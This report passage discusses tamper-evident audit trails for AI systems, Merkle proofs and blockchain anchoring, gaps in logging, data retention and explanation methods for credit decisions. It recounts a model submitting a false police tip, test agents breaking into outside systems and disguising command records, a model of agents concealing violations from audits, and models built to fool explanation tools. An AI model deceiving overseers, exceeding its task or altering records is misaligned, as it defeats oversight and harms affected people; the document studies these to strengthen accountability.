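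To build a Merkle tree from a log of eight entries, software hashes each entry, then hashes each pair of hashes together, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. The bank publishes the root.

```
                       root
               /                 \
          h(1-4)                 h(5-8)
         /      \               /      \
     h(1-2)    h(3-4)       h(5-6)    h(7-8)
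     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    1     2   3     4      5     6   7     8
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the bank gives the auditor that entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, h(1-2) and h(5-8). The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4 to get h(3-4), then combines that with h(1-2) to get h(1-4), and that with h(5-8) to get the root. If the result matches the published root, this inclusion proof shows that entry 3 was in the log when the bank published that root. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of about a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The auditor sees no entry except entry 3, which matters when the others concern other customers.

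A consistency proof shows that a log has only been added to. Suppose the bank published one root when the log had six entries and another when it had eight. The older root combines h(1-4) with h(5-6). The newer root combines h(1-4) with h(5-8), which the software made from h(5-6) and h(7-8). The bank gives the auditor h(1-4), h(5-6) and h(7-8). The auditor computes the older root from the first two hashes and the newer root from all three. If both results match the published roots, the bank has added two entries without changing the first six.

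Crosby and Wallach designed their log for an owner who is not trusted, even at the start. They assumed only that at least one auditor was honest and that people who added entries would pass the resulting roots to auditors. Their prototype could add 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, so the method was practical on the hardware of the time.

Auditors still have to ask for the proofs, because an owner who knows that nobody will ever audit a particular root can tamper with the entries under it without fear of being caught. Crosby and Wallach suggested that auditors could save effort by checking roots at random, since an owner who tampered regularly would almost certainly get caught. Random checks offer less assurance when the dispute is over a single mortgage. If auditors checked one root in a hundred, a bank that falsified 300 mortgage records would have about a 5 per cent chance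 of escaping detection, but a bank that falsified one would have a 99 per cent chance.

### Certificate Transparency and the split view

The best-known working example is Certificate Transparency, which protects the web. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a file signed by one of many certificate authorities. If an authority gives a criminal a certificate for a bank's website, by mistake or through fraud, the criminal can impersonate the bank. Before Certificate Transparency, the bank might never have found out.

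Now certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed time, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari generally reject certificates that come without such promises. The operator keeps the certificates in a Merkle tree and regularly signs and publishes the tree's root. The bank can then search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

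A dishonest operator could keep two trees, showing the bank one without the criminal's certificate and the criminal's victims one that includes it. Cryptographers call this a split view. Every inclusion and consistency proof would still succeed within its own tree. To detect a split view, observers have to compare the roots they have received, which is called gossip. Two signed roots for the same log at the same size should be identical, so a mismatch is proof of misconduct that the operator can't plausibly deny.

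An AI developer could run its audit trail the same way, but fewer people would be watching. Certificates are public, and a website's owner can recognise one it never asked for. A bank's audit trail is mostly confidential, and hardly anyone outside the bank would recognise a false approval. The bank might also send its roots to a single regulator. A customer who received an inclusion proof from the bank would then have to ask the regulator for the root, because the bank could have made a separate tree just for her.

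### Anchoring an agent's log on a blockchain

Publishing the root on a blockchain gives everyone the same copy. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so in practice no single party can change its older records. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a system that does this for AI agents. Their software records each action an agent takes, including the command that actually ran, its effects, and any human approval. It links the records in a hash chain and gathers every hundred or so into a Merkle tree. It then hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's published value and posts the 32-byte result to the blockchain, which is known as anchoring. The records stay off the blockchain.

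The price depends on where and how often the operator posts. Ethereum is a large public blockchain, and a layer-2 network is a cheaper one that settles its transactions on Ethereum in bulk. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation for 100 real postings on a test network and projected the cost from assumed fees. The table gives their figures for 100,000 actions, at one action per second.

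| Actions per posting | Time between postings | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

They also tampered with a log of 10,000 actions at ten positions. With the hash chain alone, their software detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry had a hash that could expose them. With Merkle trees added, it detected changes at all ten positions. In these tests, however, nobody repaired the later hashes after the change, as a dishonest owner would to make the false history consistent. They tested that case separately, and it is the relevant one for a dispute with the log's owner. Neither the chain nor the trees detected any of the ten false histories, but comparison with the anchored values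 exposed all of them.

Anchoring still leaves the operator some ways to cheat. It can delay a posting while it edits the latest batch, so someone has to watch for late postings. The operator also has to announce in advance which blockchain account belongs to the log, or it could anchor two histories from two accounts and later produce whichever was more convenient. If the operator loses the records, the anchored value proves that a log existed but can't be used to recover its contents.

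A tamper-evident log does not always need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They suggest that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper where the parties have already agreed on an auditor, which is roughly the position of a bank that answers to a regulator. A blockchain is easier to justify when two companies whose agents delegated work to each other are in a dispute and never agreed on a neutral record-keeper. The paper compares these options by reasoning about whom each requires people to trust, and did not test them against one another.

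The cryptography adds very little delay. Recording an action with full protection took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Roughly one action in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the software had to finish a batch and sign the posting, but an operator could do this in the background. Most of the workload was synthetic. A replay of five real runs by a coding agent, totalling only 38 actions, showed a similarly small increase.

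Nian and colleagues reported 8.3 milliseconds for their software, more than 170 times as long as those 47.6 microseconds. But most of that time is spent on work other than cryptography, such as sending each tool call's contents over a network connection and classifying them. The slowest 1 per cent of calls took 23.1 milliseconds or more.

### Entries that never reach the log

A log can lose records even if no one tampers with it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that separates planning an agent's actions from approving, executing and auditing them, and that adds each decision and execution to a shared ledger. The ledger was complete when the system handled one action at a time, but it lost 9.66 per cent of records when two programs wrote to it at once, 21.93 per cent with four and 31.32 per cent with eight. The operator received no warning,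 and the software that read the ledger silently skipped damaged lines.

Jing fixed the losses by making the programs take turns and forcing each record onto the disk before the next one. After that, no records disappeared in five repetitions with up to eight programs, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

A hash chain would not have revealed the missing records if they had disappeared before the software hashed them, because the chain over the surviving two-thirds would still have passed every check. A chain does force programs to write entries one at a time, since each entry needs the hash of the one before, so Agent Flight Recorder sends everything through a single writer.

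The ledger also became slower to search as it grew. At 50,000 lines, finding the oldest record took 676 milliseconds. Jing changed the software to read backwards from the end, which cut the time for a recent record from 164 milliseconds to less than one, but the oldest still took 228. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day reaches 50,000 lines within a month or two. A Merkle proof for a five-year-old mortgage conversation would be short, but the bank would first have to find the conversation, which could be slow without an index.

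Some events are deliberately kept out of the log. If the bank's assistant can reach the customer database by a route that bypasses the recorder, the log will omit the query and every proof will still succeed. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their design goals. They suggest that a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can attest which code it runs, could show that the software handling the agent's tool calls was an unmodified version with recording built in. They have not built this, and they expect some ways around it would remain.

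A published hash makes later changes to an entry detectable, whether or not the entry was true when it was written. If a committee's chair records an approval at a meeting that never took place, an auditor can establish roughly when the entry was added to the log, but not whether anyone met.

The same applies to the identity of the model. The approval entry contains the approved model's hash, 9f2c..., but the bank's software could write that value beside every conversation while a different model answered the customers. An auditor can hash the file on the bank's server, but that covers only the day of the visit. To connect last year's answer to a particular model, the auditor would need evidence produced during the computation, either from secure hardware or as a cryptographic proof.

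## What goes missing from records, and who may read them

A log can pass every cryptographic check and still be useless to the mortgage customer. The software may have failed to record her conversation, nobody may have read the entry in time, or the bank may tell her lawyer that it has no such record. Each of these failures has happened at a large technology company in recent years.

### Traffic that never reached the log

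Anthropic uses contractors, hired through outside vendors, to talk to its models and judge the answers. Since May 2025, some of its models have run with classifiers, separate programs that block answers likely to help someone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any of the contractors' traffic. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the failure in August in its *Risk Report* (2026), and The Next Web covers it in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

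The cause was a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off logging as well as blocking, so the affected traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". A reviewer who searched the queue of suspicious conversations would have found none from contractors, whether or not any contractor had asked something suspicious.

Anthropic could investigate only because the raw transcripts had survived elsewhere. It had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to draw out harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 random transcripts from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both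 harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

That is reasonable evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against a rare, careful attempt, because people read fewer than a hundred transcripts and the rest of the review depended on Sonnet 5 recognising harmful requests. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that other gaps of this kind, still unknown to it, were now more likely. It also corrected a February report that had rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the feedback platforms. It now rates the risk at that time as low.

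Microsoft's Copilot, the AI assistant built into its office software, had a smaller gap of the same sort. A company's audit log is supposed to record when Copilot reads a file to answer an employee's question. In July 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security firm Pistachio, found that the log did not record the access if he asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents this way without the access appearing in the log. Korman wrote in August that Microsoft had fixed the fault but did not plan to tell customers, and that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had reported the problem a year earlier. Companies that rely on those logs for legal or regulatory purposes therefore had incomplete records and no reason to suspect it.

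Comparing two independent counts might have exposed either gap, which a hash chain would not have done. The company that supplies the bank's model presumably bills the bank for every answer, so an auditor could compare the number of answers on the invoices with the number in the trail. A shortfall of 133 million exchanges would be hard to overlook, although this crude method wouldn't show what the missing conversations contained.

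### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it might have information about a case, though it had none. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. The police learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to detectives.

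Two organisations had a record of the event, and neither noticed it at the time. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the submission more than two months after it happened. By then the company could name the model, the date and the task, so logging was not the problem. If someone had already written a structural rule of the kind Nian and colleagues describe, such as a ban on submitting forms to outside websites without approval, software could have raised an alarm the same day.

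The records are too large to read in full. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Even smaller collections can be expensive to analyze. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that investigators from METR, the evaluation nonprofit, spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of one incident at OpenAI. The agents involved had left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of words or word fragments long, and 1.2 million pieces of files from a message board they had set up.

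Someone may also notice an event without grasping its importance. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar cited OpenAI's acknowledgement that one of its internal teams had seen models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but that the people who could have acted on this never learned of its significance. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic, or at the firm that built its tests, had also seen anomalous activity, such as unexpected network traffic, before 23 July. Answering that question would require an audit trail that covers people as well as models, showing who received an alert, when they opened it and what they decided.

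Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the wider category of incidents to which the tip belongs, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company withheld the affected organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they had asked it to. These are fair reasons, but without the names outsiders cannot compare Anthropic's account with the other party's records. They can do so for Philadelphia because the police issued their own statement.

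### When the defendant holds the record

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Their lawsuit, *Benavides v. Tesla*, came to trial in Miami in July 2025.

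The car's recorder had worked as intended. Within minutes of the crash, the car gathered video and sensor data into a single file, sent it to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the data, Tesla told them for years that it did not have it. The Washington Post reported that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered traces from the car's Autopilot computer, showing that the car had sent the file and Tesla's servers had received it. Tesla then found the data. Its lawyers said the company had made mistakes but had not deliberately concealed anything. The plaintiffs used the data to show jurors what the car's sensors had detected before the impact. On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and awarded damages that left it owing about $243 million.

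The plaintiffs got the file because they had the car, and its memory still held evidence of the upload. A bank's customer has nothing comparable, since her conversation with the assistant ran on somebody else's computers. If the bank gave her a signed receipt for each conversation, together with an inclusion proof, she could at least show that a record had existed on a certain date. A court can more easily order the bank to produce a document that the bank can't plausibly deny having had.

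European law will soon shift some of this burden. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and lets them presume the product was defective if the defendant fails to. The directive would have suited the Benavides family's case, but it would not help the mortgage customer, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and a bad mortgage is a purely financial loss.

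Reviewers whom a company invites may depend on it almost as heavily as an opposing lawyer does. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, and the company had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It used neither right, and METR kept all its conclusions. A review on those terms can test whether a company's reasoning follows from the facts it supplies, but it can reveal little about facts the company left out. Anthropic left some facts out of the published version. It had asked a Claude model with access to internal messages and code to check the draft, and The Next Web reports that the model objected to the complete redaction of an incident it considered among the most informative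 about the models' behaviour.

### Records that companies delete or never keep

Most records disappear because their retention period has ended. In 2025, OpenAI normally erased a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deleted it, and kept business requests sent through its API for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their requests or the model's answers after processing them.

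Such a contract would be an obvious choice for the bank, because one fewer company would hold its customers' financial details. But it also makes the bank's log the only copy. If the customer suspects that the bank has altered the log, her lawyer can't check it against a copy held by the model provider. And if the provider caused the fault, perhaps by changing a safety filter that week, it would have no record of how the filter affected her conversation.

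In *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a forum thread started by lebovic, a commenter quotes a notice from Anthropic that sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for all traffic on its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. The requirement covers traffic that reaches the models through other companies' services. Anthropic rules out using the data for training or for any purpose unrelated to safety, and promises to delete it after 30 days in "almost all cases". The commenter complained that "almost" leaves the company free to keep what it likes.

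Keeping records for thirty days is enough to catch an attack in progress, but far too short for a borrower who discovers the problem when her interest rate changes, or even for the Philadelphia police, who heard about the false tip after 81 days. The law does little about routine deletion. In American federal courts, a judge can tell jurors to assume that missing electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party should already have been preserving them for a lawsuit and destroyed them to deprive the other side of them, so a company that routinely deletes everything after a month, before anybody has complained, is usually safe.

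### Why more audits can mean more concealment

People and AI agents can also destroy or disguise evidence because they expect somebody to look for it. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, build an economic model of this. The person or agent under audit chooses whether to break a rule and, if so, how much effort to spend on hiding it. In a simplified form, breaking the rule does not pay if, for every available amount of concealment,

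p × d × S ≥ g − c

where p is the chance of an audit, d the chance that an audit finds the violation after concealment, S the penalty, g the gain from the violation and c the cost of concealing it.

Suppose a violator gains 10 points from a violation and loses 100 if it is detected. An audit always finds an undisguised violation. The violator can give up 2 points to disguise the violation, and an audit then finds it only one time in five.

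| Chance of an audit | Expected gain if open | Expected gain if disguised | Best choice | Chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 7.8 | Violate openly | 1% |
| 4% | 6 | 7.2 | Violate and disguise | 0.8% |
| 50% | −40 | −2 | Obey the rule | none |

Raising the audit rate from 1 to 4 per cent makes this violator harder to catch. Someone with less to gain, say 2 points, would break the rule at the lower rate but obey it at the higher one. More frequent audits therefore deter some violations but make the remaining violators more likely to hide what they do. A company that saw its detection rate fall could easily mistake the drop for better behaviour.

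Larger penalties can replace frequent audits. With a penalty of 1,000 points, auditing 5 per cent of the time has the same effect as the last row of the table. People can't pay fines larger than their wealth, but Gans and Holden point out that an AI developer writes the objective its agent learns from, so it can in principle make the penalty as large as it likes. Rare random audits would then deter every type of agent in the model, if the agent can't find out in advance which tasks the developer will audit and the evidence survives.

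If the violator can give up 6 points to erase the evidence completely, d is zero and the violation always earns 4 points, whatever the penalty or audit rate. The remaining options are to protect the record, to increase the points lost by erasing it, or to make the violation less attractive, for instance by giving an agent credit for stopping when it can't complete a task legitimately.

Gans and Holden apply the model to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents worked out how to make a record of their commands appear to show different actions. The main evidence withstood these attempts, which Gans and Holden blame on the small penalty and the agents' ability to learn how the scoring worked. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot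 erase*, rightly stresses that the results are theoretical predictions. Nobody has yet measured how real agents' concealment varies with the audit rate. However, the exact model does not matter for the modest practical advice that an agent should not have permission to alter the only record of what it did.

### ChatGPT conversations as evidence

Every argument so far has been for keeping more records, for longer, in more places, but the people whose conversations are recorded may disagree. The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft shows why.

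The Times and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. Much of the evidence was in users' conversations, which OpenAI deleted when users asked it to. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the exchange of evidence, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered hundreds of millions of people who had no part in the case, including those who had deleted their conversations and trusted OpenAI to erase them. It did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI kept no logs for them. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. Its duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September, but it had to keep the logs it had already preserved.

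The second dispute concerned who could read the conversations. The publishers asked for a sample of 20 million, drawn from about two years of use. OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that seemed relevant, arguing that more than 99.99 per cent had nothing to do with the case. Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. Conversations in which ChatGPT had not copied an article were also relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. In January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. The combined suits were still pending in November 2026.

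Statistically, the sample is a sensible compromise. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation out of 100,000, the publishers could expect to find about 200 examples, plenty for an estimate. If OpenAI had selected the conversations, the publishers would have had to trust the defendant's search. The privacy protection is less certain. Software can remove names and telephone numbers, but a person who describes her job, her town and her divorce may still be recognisable. The court also relied on a protective order that limits who may see the material and what they may do with it.

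### Keeping less without losing the evidence

European law creates the same tension between limiting records and keeping them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary, while the AI Act requires them to keep logs for at least six months. An organisation can in principle comply with both, because the GDPR allows it to keep what another law obliges it to keep. But the AI Act does not specify most of what a log must contain, so the bank has to decide for itself whether a customer's exact words are necessary, and it could face criticism later for either decision.

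Storing hashes in place of messages gives only limited privacy, because anyone who can guess a message can check the guess against its hash. If a log entry contains the hash of a customer's annual income, an employee can hash every whole number up to a million in about a second and find the one that matches. The bank should therefore hash each message together with a secret random number, as in a commitment, and keep that number with the message.

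The bank could also encrypt each customer's messages with a separate key and put only the encrypted text in the permanent log. To delete a customer's data, the bank destroys her key. The encrypted text becomes unreadable, but the hashes computed from it still match, so the chain remains intact and an auditor can confirm that nobody has altered the other entries. This works only if the bank has destroyed every copy of the key, which an auditor would find hard to check. Destroying the key also removes evidence, so a customer who asks for deletion and complains a year later would find nothing in the log that she could use.

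### Studying conversations without reading them

Some questions about an AI system concern patterns of use rather than any one person. In 2024 Anthropic introduced a tool for such questions, Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot that gave three outside groups access to the tool: METR and laboratories at Stanford and Oxford.

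1. The researchers write a fixed set of questions to ask about each conversation, such as what task the user is working on, or whether the assistant pushes back at any point.
2. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations from a set period.
3. A Claude model reads each conversation in the sample and answers the questions.
4. Software counts the answers to numerical and multiple-choice questions. It converts each open-ended answer into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar answers have similar numbers, and sorts them into groups, called clusters, around a chosen number of central points.
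5. Claude writes a name and a short description for each cluster, without identifying details.
6. The software removes or merges clusters with too few conversations or users.
7. Anthropic's staff read the descriptions of all the clusters, redact some, and give the researchers the rest along with the counts.

The researchers never see a conversation. In the pilot, they first tested and revised their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Each group then received results from about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. METR's results came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and spanned the release of a new model so that METR could compare how people worked before and after it.

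Anthropic limited itself to reviewing the studies for users' privacy, information that would help people misuse Claude, its own confidential information and accuracy. It could not block an unflattering finding. It redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the open-ended clusters, which covered between 3 and 4.3 per cent of the conversations. It also dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading results. It gave a brief reason for each removal, and said that among clusters describing misuse, it had redacted only those that explained how users got around its safeguards.

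To test the privacy protection, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London the published clusters, two weeks and $1,000 of credit for using Claude. The team tried to identify users and failed, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. The test is encouraging, but a determined attacker might have more than two weeks, and a minimum cluster size, unlike differential privacy, sets no mathematical limit on what an outsider can learn. For example, a small number left out of a table can sometimes be found by subtraction. If the table shows that 70 of 100 users had low frustration and 29 had medium, the remaining user must have had high frustration.

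The tool's descriptions may be inaccurate. In a check for the original 2024 paper, about 3 per cent of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster, but that check covered only topics. Nobody had validated the tool's judgements of how the assistant behaved or how the user felt, which matter most for accountability. Anthropic warns that the model tends to find a fault in every conversation if the question assumes there is one, and that its instructions slightly bias it towards clusters that describe harm. It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Running the tool twice on the same conversations also produces different clusters, so Anthropic advises researchers to use multiple-choice questions to measure how common something is.

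Anthropic published the exact results that the three groups received, so anyone can check the groups' conclusions against them, but nobody outside the company can check the results against the conversations. An outsider has to trust that Anthropic drew the sample as described, that the software ran on that sample, that Claude read it accurately, and that the redacted clusters contained what the company said they did. Anthropic could reduce the need for trust on the first point by publishing a commitment to the sample before each study. An auditor with permission to read the conversations could then confirm that the company had not swapped or dropped any.

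Studies of this kind also can't settle an individual complaint. The minimum cluster size is meant to hide rare cases, so a single false tip to the police would not appear in the results. The pilot excluded business customers, so it did not cover conversations between a bank's assistant and a borrower.

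## Explaining a single decision

A borrower who complains usually wants to know why the bank made the decision it did. Suppose the mortgage assistant files her application, and a separate scoring model, which turns facts about an applicant into a number, gives her 65 points. The pass mark is 70, so the bank refuses the loan. The audit trail can show which version of the model produced the score, but not which facts about her affected it. Lenders, employers and auditors have several methods for finding this out, most of which probe the model from outside after it has made the decision. These methods suit models with a limited number of meaningful inputs, or features, such as income or years of experience. The assistant's own advice comes from a language model, which needs different tools.

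### Dividing a score among the features

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted his solution to explain predictions. Its method, SHAP, treats the model's input features as the players and its output score as the winnings.

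To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the scoring model uses only income and debt. An applicant with average values for both scores 50. Replacing the averages with the borrower's own values gives these scores:

| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| average | average | 50 |
| hers | average | 70 |
| average | hers | 40 |
| hers | hers | 65 |

Her income raises her score by 20 points if it is added first (from 50 to 70) and by 25 if it is added after her debt (from 40 to 65). Its Shapley value is the average of the two, +22.5. Her debt lowers her score by 10 points if it is added first and by 5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is −7.5. The two values add up to 15, the difference between her score with neither factor (50) and with both (65).

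With more features, the calculation averages over every possible order. For feature i out of n features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when those features have the borrower's values and the rest have average ones. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is how much the score changes when feature i is added to S. With two features, each share is one half.

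Lundberg and Lee proved that among methods that explain a prediction by adding up contributions, only this one has a certain set of desirable properties, including that the contributions account for the whole score. The proof takes v as given, though, so somebody has to decide what the score "without her debt" means.

The number of sets also grows quickly. A model with 30 features has more than a billion sets, so software usually estimates the values. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the general-purpose version of SHAP makes these estimates by assuming that features are independent. Income and debt are rarely independent, since people who earn more can borrow more.

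### Small changes and reversed decisions

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, estimates how the score would respond to small changes in the borrower's record:

1. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the record.
2. The scoring model scores each copy.
3. The software fits a simple formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.

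With money in thousands, the result might be

score ≈ 65 + 1.25 × extra income − 2 × extra debt

This is a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single case and may be badly wrong elsewhere. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) points out that the surrogate's weights need not account for the whole gap between her score and the average. The weights also depend on how much the copies differ from the original, and because the software makes the copies at random, two runs can give different formulas.

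A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with 4,000 more income you would have been approved". This is compatible with the applicant's Shapley values, which correctly count her income as a large advantage. Her income is well above the average applicant's, and a still higher one would have taken her score past the approval threshold of 70.

The counterfactual is by far the easiest of the three to check. An auditor adds 4,000 to her income, runs the same version of the model again, and sees whether it approves her. This requires only black-box access and a way to confirm the version. But if the surrogate formula is right, 2,500 less debt would also have been enough, and the bank chooses which of these true statements to give her. A counterfactual also describes only the model, and changing one input in real life can change others. If she changes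 employer to earn the extra 4,000, she loses her years in the job, which might lower her score in a fuller model. Counterfactuals are even less stable in hiring, because whether two more years' experience would have put a candidate on the shortlist depends on who else applied.

### Compared with whom?

The Shapley values above compare the borrower with an average applicant. The bank could reasonably compare her with people who only just passed instead. Suppose those people score 70, earn more than she does and owe almost as much. An applicant with her income and their debt would score 66, and one with their income and her debt would score 69. Her income now contributes −4 and her debt −1. Her record and the model are the same, but the main factor against her is now her income, whereas debt was the only one when she was compared with the average applicant.

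In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) found the same effect in a more realistic simulation. Their applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a payment and was using 53 per cent of her available credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the missed payment was the largest factor. Her credit use became the largest factor when she was compared with passing applicants whose payment histories were more like hers, and who used 27 per cent of their credit on average.

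Overlapping features cause a related problem. If a model has two features that record the same missed payment, averaging over the orders can divide its effect between them, and both may rank below a less important factor. Swapping features one at a time can also create impossible applicants. For example, the share of credit in use is the balance divided by the limit, so the balance can't change while the share and limit stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by treating the three features as one block.

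### When explanations disagree

Different explanation methods often attribute the same decision to different features. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 per cent of the data scientists interviewed said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. Greater agreement would make the work of a bank's compliance staff easier, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

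Explanations of the same decision can disagree, and so can the tests an auditor might use to find out which one is faithful. Suppose a bank's model refuses any applicant with high debt or a recent missed payment, and one applicant has both. The bank gives "high debt" as its explanation. One common test keeps the debt and neutralises everything else. The model still refuses, so the explanation passes. Another test removes only the debt. The model still refuses, because of the missed payment, so the explanation fails.

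*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines these two tests and a third, which checks how well the stated contributions predict changes in the score. It shows that any two of the three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The paper argues that the usual definition of faithfulness is incomplete and that the purpose of the explanation has to fill the gaps. When the researchers applied this idea to a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons for refusal, the setting justified some of its choices and left others open. I expect this to be the normal result, so an auditor should make the bank commit to a test before anyone knows which explanations pass it.

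Many methods for explaining an image-recognition model's decision produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that supposedly mattered to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested such methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then change drastically. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed, and looked much like the output of software that traces edges. Some simpler methods passed the test.

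Later work made both results less clear-cut. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the failures might be due to the chosen tasks rather than the methods. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that maps containing no useful information can do well on the randomisation test. Failing the test is still grounds for suspicion, but passing it is weak evidence that a map is faithful.

### Explanations that mislead on purpose

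In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that someone can build a model that discriminates against real applicants while the explanation tools LIME and SHAP attribute its decisions to harmless features. The deception works on the tools themselves, so an auditor who ran them on the correct model would be fooled too. Comparing the model's actual decisions for different groups of applicants would be a better check.

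A bank that wants a convenient explanation seldom needs to go that far. It can try several defensible comparison groups and methods and report the result that is hardest to dispute. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier legal research that warned of this.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of trying to explain black boxes. An after-the-fact explanation can't match the model in every case, because one that did could replace the model. If an explanation is right for 90 per cent of loan decisions, a borrower doesn't know whether hers is among the 10 per cent it gets wrong. Rudin also argued that readable models are not necessarily less accurate when the data consists of meaningful features. Her best-known example is a list of three rules about age, sex and previous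 offences, which predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used.

Lenders have long had readable models, such as the traditional scorecard, which gives points for each feature and adds them up. Its weakness, according to Sudjianto and Burakov, is that a borrower using 85 per cent of their credit gets the same points for that feature whether they have a spotless fifteen-year record or a two-year record full of late payments. More complex models can score the two cases differently.

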